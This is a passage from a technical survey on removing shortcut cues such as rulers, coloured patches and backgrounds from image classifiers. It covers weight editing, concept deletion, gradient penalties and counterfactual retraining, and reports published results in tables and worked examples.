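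| Network and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 of 12 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 of 12 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 of 12 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

These rates are far above chance, since no pair passed when Li matched features with an autoencoder whose directions were random. Still, many ablations did not carry over, even between features with similar directions. In DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 closely matched pairs failed. Replacing the single matched feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the second autoencoder helped only slightly, so most failures cannot be explained by that autoencoder splitting the feature into several parts alone.

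Li sampled features at random and did not test any shortcuts, so a feature for rulers might be more or less stable than average. Either way, someone who removes a "ruler" feature and later retrains the autoencoder should test the new feature's effect on the output, not just look for the direction most like the old one. Even a perfect match would show only that the two edits do the same thing, not that either removes the shortcut.

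### Which layer to edit

Every one of these edits happens at some depth in the network, and the choice can decide whether it works. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how long a cue's effect stays removable from the place where the cue appeared. They ran a classifier on an image and on a copy without the cue. At one layer at a time, they then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, and let the rest of the network run. If $h_c$ is the score of the class predicted for the original image, the share of the cue's effect that this removes is

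$$W_l = \frac{h_c(\text{original})-h_c(\text{edited at layer } l)}{h_c(\text{original})-h_c(\text{copy without the cue})} .$$

Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If the edit at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.3, $W_l$ is 0.9. If the same edit at a later layer lowers it only to 7.7, $W_l$ is 0.1, so at that layer most of the cue's influence must reach the output from other locations.

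Wang and Lu call this later stage evidence lock-in. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object. Between 86% and 93% of image-cue pairs reached lock-in, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The best edit before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best edit after it.

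A standard vision transformer computes its answer from a single summary vector, so replacing the image patches after the last layer cannot change the answer. Replacing them usually stops having any effect well before the last layer, at a depth that varies from image to image.

To use this variation, Wang and Lu trained a small module to choose the layer for each image and another to fill in the cue's location as if the cue were absent. They did not change the classifier after its initial training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% without correction to 93.8% on Waterbirds, and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Using the best single layer for all images gave 91.4% and 73.9%. The method needs an outline of the cue in every image, so it would not work for a colour cast or a scanner's noise.

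Late projections may still help despite lock-in, because P-ClArC can remove a direction at every location, including those the cue's influence has spread to. But by then the network may have mixed the cue with its evidence for the class. Bareeva and colleagues always corrected after the last convolutional layer, so their results don't show whether correcting earlier would have removed more of the reflection's effect. Linhardt and colleagues found that images with and without coloured patches were easiest to tell apart near the input, which is a reason to test early layers for such cues.

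Editing several layers avoids having to choose one. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at the first layer, fit it again at the next layer using the edited activations, and continue through the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes what the later layers receive. In a language model with seven billion parameters, erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model was using the information that the edits removed. Whether the same procedure would remove a skin-cancer classifier's reliance on rulers without making its diagnoses less accurate is an open question.

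## Can a classifier's prediction rules be rewritten directly?

Projection and erasure only remove information. An edit to the weights can also specify what should replace it, for example by making a network process snow under a vehicle as if it were road. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2021) does this with a method developed for image generators. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu et al., 2020) introduced the method and used it to remove watermarks from generated images and put trees on top of church towers.

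### A layer as a memory

The method treats one layer as a memory. At each location in the image, the layer receives a list of numbers $k$, the key, and multiplies it by its weights $W$ to get the value $v = Wk$ that later layers receive. To make snow count as road, we take the key $k_*$ that snow produces and the value $v_*$ that road produces, and look for new weights that turn the first into the second. Many weight matrices would do so, and Bau and colleagues choose the one that disturbs the other associations least. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of ordinary images, the problem is

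$$\min_{W_1} \lVert V - W_1 K\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1 k_* = v_* .$$

If the original weights $W_0$ minimise the same error without the constraint, the solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0 k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*} .$$

Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, so the edit has rank one. It changes the value of any other key $k$ by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)$. Suppose snow has the key $(1,1)$, and the first unit is also active in many other pictures, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.01, 1)$, and the value for a picture with the key $(1,0)$ changes only about 1% as much as the value for snow. If the edit used $k_*$ as its direction instead of $C^{-1}k_*$, it would change half as much.

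Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, for which no exact formula exists, so the method keeps the direction fixed and searches for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applies the same update to language models.

An edit needs very little data. For the snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues marked the road in one photograph of a police van and replaced it with a snow texture. The keys came from the altered copy and the values from the original. The edit used no class labels, though computing $C$ required a large set of ordinary images.

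### Snow on the road and a note saying "iPod"

The researchers tested the snow edit on real photographs from seven road-related ImageNet classes, with about 20 photographs for most classes. The edit, made using a single picture of a police van, reduced errors across several classes, while fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. It fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images.

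This edit fixes a failure but leaves the network dependent on the road. Santurkar and colleagues had found that ImageNet networks rely on the road to recognise some vehicles, such as racing cars. After the edit, the network treats snow as road, but it recognises a racing car on grass no more easily than before.

Their second edit does target a spurious cue. A CLIP model classified household objects as iPods when someone stuck a note that read "iPod" on them. The edit, again made from one example, mapped the written word to blank paper. It corrected all the errors, though the test covered only six kinds of object. Fine-tuning one layer corrected some of the errors. Fine-tuning that layer and all later ones corrected most, but the network then misclassified other objects as teapots, the class of the training example, and became less accurate on real iPods.

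In a larger test, the researchers altered one concept at a time in existing photographs, such as by giving wheels a wooden texture. They edited or fine-tuned networks using three examples from one class, then counted how many of the errors caused by the alterations disappeared. Fine-tuning helped on that class but usually caused more errors than it fixed on other classes. Editing often reduced errors on those other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Editing was less effective without the rank-one restriction, probably because the network overfitted to the few examples.

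"Three examples" slightly understates the data required. The researchers chose the layer and other settings using 30% of the altered images, including images from other classes. They rejected settings that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 points and made no edit if no settings met that limit. The snow and iPod edits reused settings that had worked well in this test.

In a ResNet, skip connections carry a layer's input around it, which can weaken or cancel an edit to that layer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last layer before each skip connection rejoins the main path.

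### Editing away a coloured patch

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use rank-one edits to correct a network's reliance on the coloured patches in ISIC images. The key comes from an image with a patch, and the value comes from the same image after a person has covered the patch with skin from elsewhere in it. They argue that the method suits shortcuts better than new concepts, because the network has already seen patches in training, so $C$ accounts for their keys, and because the network already produces suitable values for clean skin.

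Researchers usually edit the last convolutional layer, but Yang and colleagues found that the best layer to edit varies. Their method attributes the difference between the two pictures' outputs to each layer, edits the layer with the largest attribution along the edit direction, and repeats until the difference is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

| Correction | Cleaned images used | All test images | Without patches | With patches |
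|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Edit to the last layer | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Edit to the chosen layers | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

The best edit reduced the network's accuracy advantage on patched images from 26 points to 1.5 by lowering accuracy on those images. The network got no better at diagnosing lesions without patches. These figures also don't show how often a patch would still hide a melanoma. However, editing did much less damage than projection in a test with a planted pattern. When each method used 20 cleaned images, projection (P-ClArC) cut accuracy on clean images of the affected class from 94.4% to 16.9%, while editing left it at 94.3%.

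Other recent methods change what an edit protects or how much it covers. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects medical vision transformers with changes confined to a null space. In the notation above, such a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, so the values for all protected keys stay unchanged. Removing a shortcut this way would require leaving the artifact's keys out of the protected set, because otherwise the constraint would preserve the shortcut too. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) changes the rule for a whole class instead of correcting individual images.

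Language-model agents can now edit weights too. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz in which agents edited image classifiers on request. The agents almost always made a rank-one change to the final layer, and accuracy ended up three to four points lower than the unedited network's.

Li and colleagues had an agent repair technical faults in vision models, such as reversed colour channels, without telling it what was wrong. On five unfamiliar types of fault, it repaired all 15 models, while a script written for other faults repaired 4. But each of these faults had a known repair that restored the original model, whereas a network that learned a shortcut in training has no earlier, correct version to restore.

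### Deleting a named concept

Rules are easier to edit when the prediction is a weighted sum of named concepts. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert an existing network into this form. They measure its activations along a CAV $c_i$ for each concept and train a linear layer on the results:

$$h_k(x) = b_k + \sum_i w_{ki}\,\frac{a(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2} .$$

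If the network is CLIP, the vector for the concept's name can replace the CAV. To delete a concept from a class, a user sets the concept's weight for that class to zero. This can leave the class with low scores relative to other classes, so a second version scales up the remaining positive weights until the class's positive weights add up to the same total as before. If "table" has weights of 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "legs", deleting "dog" changes the other two to 4 and 2.

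Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on ten tasks in which one class always appeared with something else in training, such as tables with dogs, but without it in the test. A hybrid version of the model adds a residual term $r_k \cdot a(x)$, which uses the activations directly to recover accuracy lost by relying on concepts alone.

| Model | Unedited | Companion deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned on images like the test images |
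|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Concepts and residual | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Without any new images, the edit achieved nearly half the gain of fine-tuning. Deletion alone accounted for only about three of the nine points, so much of the benefit probably came from restoring the balance between classes.

In a user study, 30 volunteers edited models for nine such tasks without knowing the companion. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and removed 3.65 of them on average, in about 34 seconds per task. Accuracy on that class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the volunteers' judgement helped. But the study reports accuracy only for the affected class, and the edits could have lowered accuracy on other classes.

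### What a deleted weight leaves behind

Setting the weight for "dog" to zero doesn't make the score independent of dogs. Suppose adding a dog to a picture shifts the activations by $p$. After the deletion, the score still changes by

$$\sum_{i \neq \text{dog}} w_{ki}\,\frac{c_i\cdot p}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2} + r_k\cdot p .$$

Suppose there is no residual, the vectors are $(1,0)$ for "dog" and $(0.8,0.6)$ for "fur", their weights are 2 and 3, and $p=(1,0)$. Adding a dog originally raises the score by 4.4. Deleting "dog" from the list of concepts reduces this increase to 2.4, but rescaling then raises the weight of "fur" to 5, which brings the increase back up to 4.0. The model therefore still depends on dogs almost as much as before, even though "dog" is no longer in the list.

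The shortcut can also persist through the residual after the edit. In the ten tasks, the hybrid gained less than the concepts-only model, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the residual still carried information about the companion. But in the user study the two gained about the same (9.4 and 9.9 points), so the residual does not always preserve much of the shortcut. Leaving out the residual can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network scored 70.1%, the hybrid 68.0% and the concepts-only model 52.0%.

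Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested concept deletion on Waterbirds. When six people removed concepts they considered spurious from a post-hoc bottleneck model, worst-group accuracy fell from 25.8% to 13.9% on average, with large differences between sessions. When a language model chose the concepts, accuracy fell to 2.5%. In PIP-Net, a model whose concepts are typical image patches, people's deletions raised worst-group accuracy slightly, from 71.9% to 74.4%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that accuracy fell in the post-hoc model because it had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and had relied on the background at the expense of valid concepts.

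Concept names can also mislead the person editing the model. One of the post-hoc model's top concepts for landbirds was "tree-clinging-like body". The name describes a bird, so a user would probably keep the concept, but its vector may also respond to trees.

*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) approximates the model that training without the concept would have produced, rather than only setting the concept's weight to zero. This should help when the remaining weights work poorly without the removed concept. But a model retrained on the same biased data could rely more on another background concept, and an accurate approximation would do the same.

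### A rule table for a skin-cancer classifier

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, let users write rules such as "never focus on rulers", but enforce them through training. They found candidate artifacts with a variant of SpRAy that clusters attribution maps together with the images. A person named the clusters, which included dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets. The researchers then fitted CAVs for these five artifacts and for 12 clinical concepts, and replaced the classifier's final layer with a small network that uses only the 17 concept scores.

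The user's rule becomes a table $H$, with a 1 for each concept the classifier should ignore. Training adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{b,d} H_{bd}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial s_{bd}} \sum_c \hat y_{bc}\right)^{2} ,$$

where $s_{bd}$ is the score of concept $d$ for image $b$ and $\hat y_{bc}$ is the output for class $c$. The penalty grows if a small change in the "ruler" score would change the output.

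For the test, Yan and colleagues assembled ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 ISIC images divided into five parts. In each part, all the training images of one class had the same artifact, but the test images of that class did not.

| Artifact and affected class | Ordinary network | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 83.2% |
| Hair, benign | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 75.9% |
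| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 62.2% |

The rule against using dark corners raised accuracy on melanomas from 23.5% to 85.0%. The other gains were smaller, and the one for rulers was well within the variation between training runs. A rule against using dark skin raised the AUC on photographs of dark skin only from 57.9% to 60.0%.

Direct editing failed on the dark-corner images. Deleting the concept's weight from a linear layer and rescaling the rest gave 57.2%, lower than the uncorrected network, because the edit hurt performance on the benign class. The training penalty did no better with a linear layer (47.1%). With an ordinary two-layer network, the penalty gave 83.1%, about the same as with the logic-based layer that Yan and colleagues preferred. The improvement therefore seems to require both the penalty and a nonlinear layer, but not logical rules.

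It is less clear what the corrected classifier relies on instead. The CAVs recognised every artifact perfectly on held-out images but were only 62.5% to 77.5% accurate for the clinical concepts. The classifier may combine several weak clinical signs, or a score labelled "irregular streaks" may also reflect something nobody has named. Its explanations no longer show dark corners, but they use the same gradient that the training penalised, so the higher accuracy is better evidence that the rule worked.

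## Does retraining with feedback on concepts cure shortcuts?

Deleting a concept's weight failed on the dark-corner images, while Yan and colleagues' rule worked because they enforced it during training. Their method is a form of explanatory interactive learning, which *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applies to neural networks. A person checks a network's prediction and an explanation of it, such as an attribution map, and corrects whichever is wrong. The network then trains on the corrections. The main aim is to correct right answers reached for wrong reasons, which someone checking only the labels would miss.

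### Penalising the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turn the correction into an extra term in the training objective. For each image $n$, a person supplies a mask $A$, with $A_{nd}=1$ for every pixel $d$ that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

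The first sum is the usual classification error, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The middle term grows when a small change to a masked pixel would change the predicted probabilities, and the last term discourages large weights $\theta$. With two classes, if $p$ is the predicted probability of one class and $z$ is its log odds, the derivative in the middle term equals $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x_{nd}$, so the penalty is strongest for confident predictions.

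Developers normally choose $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on a validation set, but that set usually contains the same cue as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the classification error. They tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade matched the digit in training and was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test. Adding the penalty raised its score to about 96%, as high as that of the same network trained on digits without squares.

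Schramowski and colleagues also describe an alternative called CAIPI, which changes the data instead of the objective. A person marks the parts of an image that the explanation wrongly highlights. The program adds copies of the image in which those parts are randomised or replaced but the label stays the same, so the marked parts no longer help to predict the label. CAIPI doesn't use gradients, so it works with any model. On pictures of clothes with similar corner squares, test accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one altered copy per image and to 85% with three, the same accuracy as with the gradient penalty.

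These are easy cases. The squares never overlap the object, and the researchers simulated a user who marked every one correctly.

### Sugar beet leaves on agar

Schramowski and colleagues also tested the penalty on a cue that nobody had planted. They cut discs from healthy sugar beet leaves and from leaves infected with leaf spot disease, and laid them on agar, a nutrient gel. A camera recorded each disc daily for five days, at wavelengths extending well beyond visible light. This gave 2,410 images, 504 of healthy discs and 1,906 of infected ones.

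A network that used all the wavelengths reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. That was suspiciously high, since only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Clustering the attribution maps with a version of SpRAy showed that the network recognised infected discs by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar around infected leaves did reflect light differently.

A plant physiologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason, so the masks covered everything except the leaf. The researchers retrained the network with a penalty on the gradients at its last convolutional layer. They had no images without the agar cue, so they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform value:

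| Background in the test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

After the correction, the maps highlighted the leaf and often the spots. But the researchers had chosen the penalty's strength by looking at such maps, so the accuracies are better evidence that the correction worked. With the last kind of background, the original network did no better than chance, while the corrected one still classified most discs correctly. Its accuracy was 8 to 13 points lower than on the original images, perhaps because it still used the agar somewhat or because the uniform backgrounds differed from its training images.

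The correction failed for a second network, which used only red, green and blue and kept relying on the background at every penalty strength from 0.1 to 1,000. The researchers explain that the corrected all-wavelength network mainly used light outside the visible range, which the second network did not receive and a penalty could not supply.

They also applied the penalty to the source tag on horse pictures. The maps stopped highlighting the tag, and accuracy over five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected when the test pictures also carry the tag. But without a test on untagged horses, the drop could equally mean that the penalty damaged valid features.

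### When the cue is a property of the object

A mask can mark a corner of an image as irrelevant, but not the colour of an object or the number of objects. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gives the example of handwritten digits whose colour corresponds to the digit in training. A network scored 100% in training and 23% on a test with different colours. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the attribution map correctly highlighted the zero. Masking those pixels would hide the digit along with its colour.

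To study such cases, the researchers built CLEVR-Hans3, a collection of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Every scene in one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training and validation images, that cube is always grey, and a small sphere in another class is always metal. The third class has no such cue. In the test images, the cube's colour and the sphere's material vary.

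One study compared an ordinary convolutional network with a two-part model. The first part lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second part predicts the class from this list. A person can correct the second part by marking entries in the list, such as "grey", instead of marking pixels.

| Model and feedback | Validation, cue present | Test, cue varies |
|---|---|---|
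| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| The same, with masks of the relevant objects | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Two-part model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| The same, with concept feedback | 100.0% | 91.3% |

The masks made the network's maps highlight the right objects but hardly changed its accuracy. In a version with seven classes, they raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, so they can sometimes help with such cues.

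The concept feedback in the table was unusually generous. The simulated user supplied the true rule for each class, and the researchers had trained the first part on labelled scenes. In a more realistic test, the user gave a single rule for all images, that grey should never matter. This cured the shortcut, raising accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. If the overall figure is the average of the three classes, average accuracy on the other two fell from about 96% to 83%, apparently because of the rule.

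### Penalising a group of pixels

Another way round the limits of single pixels is to penalise what a whole group of them contributes. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, use contextual decomposition, which passes an image through the network while keeping two running totals. For a group of pixels $S$, it splits the class scores into

$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x) ,$$

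where $\beta_S$ is the contribution of the group, including interactions within it, and $\gamma_S$ is the rest. Training adds a penalty proportional to the difference between $\beta_S$ and a target that the user sets, which is zero for a pixel group that should not matter. The calculation needs only a forward pass, so it uses less memory than a penalty on gradients.

Rieger and colleagues tested this on 21,654 ISIC images, where about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had coloured patches. A program marked areas as patches if their colour differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. This avoided manual labelling, but on darker skin the same rule could mark healthy skin or even the lesion as a patch.

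| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Penalty on pixel gradients | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Penalty on the patch's contribution | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The gain over ordinary training is small, and leaving out the patched images achieved half of it. The pixel-gradient method may have done poorly partly because its memory use required small batches, which also limited the search for good settings. More importantly, neither test set contains a melanoma with a patch, so the figures don't measure whether a patch would still make a model miss a cancer, the failure that Xiang and colleagues tested by inserting patches.

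The method can also discourage reliance on colour by penalising the contributions of single pixels, which have colour but no shape. Rieger and colleagues tested this on coloured digits whose colours were inverted in the test set. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, and the penalty raised accuracy to 31.0%. That is above the 10% expected from guessing, but the network still misclassified most of the digits.

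### Penalising a concept direction

RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason class artifact compensation, moves the penalty from pixels to a CAV. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, fit the CAV to images with and without the cue, then train the network further with the objective

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\Big(\nabla_a\big[m\cdot h(a(x))\big]\cdot v\Big)^2 .$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, which keeps the network accurate. In the penalty, $a(x)$ is the activations at the chosen layer, $h$ is the class scores that the later layers compute from them, and $v$ is the CAV. For a single class, the expression inside the large brackets is the sensitivity used in TCAV, which measures how the class score changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. Squaring it penalises a cue equally whether it raises or lowers the class score. The number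 $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The vector $m$ contains one number per class and determines which classes the penalty covers. If the network wrongly links a timestamp to the fish "tench", a user can set $m$ to 1 for "tench" and 0 for all other classes, so that "digital clock" can still use digits. To correct every class, Dreyer and colleagues randomly set each entry to 1 or −1 for each image. If every entry were 1, a cue that raises one class's score by 3 and lowers another's by 3 would incur no penalty, because the two effects would cancel. With random signs, the penalty for this cue is either 0 or 36, and its average of 18 is the sum of the two squared effects.

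The layers up to the CAV stay frozen during this training, because otherwise the network could represent the cue along a different direction and the penalty would apply to the wrong direction.

The researchers planted a cue in one class of each of three datasets: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin images, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. In CelebA, they used an existing correlation between collars and non-blond hair. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy, first on clean images and then on images with the cue.

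| Cue | No correction | Penalty on pixels | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| Hidden message | 76.2% / 34.9% | 76.7% / 42.8% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 68.7% / 43.5% | 68.6% / 49.6% | 68.5% / 62.6% |
| Collar | 93.7% / 82.8% | 93.7% / 91.2% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

The pixel penalty worked for the collar, which has a clear location, but did nothing for brightness, where the mask had to cover the whole X-ray. RR-ClArC helped with all four cues, but it still left a gap of 17 points for the hidden message. In other networks, it sometimes lowered accuracy more. In EfficientNet-B0, for example, accuracy on clean skin images fell from 84.2% to 78.7%.

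The result depends on the quality of the CAV. In VGG-16, pattern CAVs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change in activations that the planted cues caused, while CAVs from classifier weights stayed below 0.6. Models corrected with pattern CAVs were also more accurate on images with the cue.

### Changing the images instead

DISC, the method in *Discover and Cure* (2023), changes the training images to break the correlation, whereas the penalties leave the images as they are. It starts from a bank of example pictures for many concepts and looks for concepts whose influence on the classifier is unstable across parts of the data. It then blends pictures of those concepts into the training images of classes that lack them. For instance, if the classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds, DISC would blend pictures of water into photographs of landbirds.

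DISC remeasures the classifier's sensitivity at every pass through the data, because the classifier may learn different spurious correlations at different stages of training. It doesn't need a person to inspect each explanation. But it can only find cues that are in the concept bank, and an unstable concept may still be relevant.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, needs no list of concepts. It uses a generator like the one DeGrave and colleagues built for their skin-cancer audit, which alters an image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who may be a person or another model, then says whether the true class has changed as well. One round for a skin-lesion classifier that relies on coloured patches might go like this:

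1. The classifier correctly calls a lesion malignant. The generator looks for a small change that makes it answer "benign", and adds an orange patch beside the lesion.
2. A dermatologist, as the teacher, sees that the lesion itself is the same and labels the altered image "malignant".
3. For another melanoma, the generator makes the lesion's colour and outline more regular. The dermatologist agrees that this one now looks benign, so the classifier was right to change its answer.
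4. The altered images join the training data with the teacher's labels, and the classifier trains on them.

Suppose the original data contained 50 patched benign lesions and no patched malignant ones. If the round adds 50 patched melanomas, half of the patched lesions are malignant and the patch no longer predicts the diagnosis. In the next round, the generator has to find some other change, which may expose another shortcut. The process can stop when most changes that alter the classifier's answer also alter the teacher's.

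CFKD and CAIPI both add altered images with the correct label. CAIPI requires a person to mark a region, while the CFKD generator can also change brightness or colour across the whole image. Of the corrections that Delzer and Bender compared, only CFKD did not need group labels. It also improved accuracy most consistently, although Bender had helped to develop it.

### Concept masks without human labels

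Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, replace the human teacher with two other models. GPT-4o-mini proposes concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and an image-segmentation system outlines them in the training pictures. The researchers drop concepts that the system rarely finds. Further training then rewards the network for placing relevance inside the outlines and penalises relevance elsewhere. If $\Phi_p$ is the relevance of position $p$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $S$ is the set of positions inside the outlines, this part of the loss is

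$$-\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\notin S}\log(1-\Phi_p) ,$$

where $\bar S$ contains all the other positions. Another term encourages the network to keep its own predictions, because accuracy collapses without it.

The training used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three vision transformers and one convolutional network.

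| Test pictures | Classes used in the training | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that ordinary networks get wrong | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied poses and settings | +6.1 | +6.5 |
| ImageNet-R, art and other depictions | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | +2.4 | +0.8 |

The gains on unused classes are good evidence that the networks learned something more general than which outlines belong to which class. Of the four collections of unusual pictures, the two that contain photographs show the largest gains, and drawings, which have little background, show the smallest. This pattern would be expected if the networks relied less on background, but none of these collections tests one particular shortcut.

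It is less clear that the concepts themselves matter. For one transformer, ViT-B, using outlines of concepts gave 26.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, and using outlines of the whole object gave 24.1%. But the concept version's accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 27.8% in other experiments in the same paper, so a two-point advantage is weak evidence that concepts help. In another experiment, removing the reward for relevance inside the outlines left accuracy on ImageNet-A unchanged, while removing the penalty for relevance outside them lowered it from 24.1% to 19.1%. So most of the benefit on ImageNet-A seems to come from discouraging the use of the background.

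The language model can also propose a shortcut as a concept. Elisha and colleagues regard water as useful context for recognising a duck, so their method would train the network to use it. This may be sensible for ordinary photographs, but by the same reasoning, a chest drain could count as a sign of a collapsed lung in a medical dataset.

### The price of feedback

Feedback on a small share of the images can be enough. In an experiment with tiny coloured pictures, Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to another with about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data. Fifty masks were enough when every training batch included some of the masked images. A CAV requires only a label for each example image, and Pahde and colleagues reduce the labelling work by ranking the remaining images for a person to check.

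Ross and colleagues also suggest a way to start without masks. They train a network, penalise the next one for using whatever the first one used most, and repeat. An expert then chooses among networks that reach similar accuracy for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but some later networks used the squares again.

The added computation is a smaller burden. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments with VGG-16, RR-ClArC lengthened training by about 20%, while the penalty on pixels lengthened it by about 73%.

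A reliable teacher is harder to find. Schramowski and colleagues found that people do object to wrong reasons they can recognise. They showed 106 participants 30 tiny black-and-white images, along with answers from a supposedly learning AI that became more accurate over time. Trust rose with accuracy when participants saw no explanations, but not when the explanations showed the AI settling on a wrong rule. But these participants knew the correct rule. A dermatologist often can't say whether brown spots near a lesion should count, and wrong feedback will train the network to use the wrong features. In CFKD, a teacher model that shares the classifier's shortcut would label the patched melanoma "benign" and make the problem worse.

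### Keeping the cue while satisfying the penalty

A network can also reduce the penalty to zero and continue to use the cue. Suppose one unit has an activation $r$ of 2 when a ruler is present and 0 otherwise, and the later layers add

$$\min\{1,\ \max(0,\ r-0.5)\}$$

to the melanoma score. A ruler then raises the score by 1. But the slope of this function is zero at both 0 and 2, so a penalty on gradients finds nothing to correct in any of the images. TCAV would miss the dependence for the same reason, since it uses the same gradient. Altered images would reveal it immediately, because they change $r$ from 0 to 2 instead of by a tiny amount.

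Something similar may have happened in Pahde and colleagues' vision transformers, where the penalty removed the measured sensitivity to the CAV but barely improved accuracy on skin images with the planted circle.

Masks applied late in a network have a related weakness. Wang and Lu found that information about a cue spreads beyond its original location as an image passes through the layers. In the sugar beet network, activations at the leaf's position in the last convolutional layer could therefore contain information about the agar. The penalty covered only positions outside the leaf, so the network may still be using the agar even if the map highlights only the leaf.

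## How can one tell whether a correction worked?

When Pahde and colleagues corrected their vision transformers, the measured sensitivity to a planted circle disappeared, but accuracy on skin images with the circle barely rose. Judged by sensitivity alone, the correction would have looked successful. The other common tests also miss things, so whether a correction appears to have worked can depend on which test a researcher chooses.

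### A lower score with the same answer

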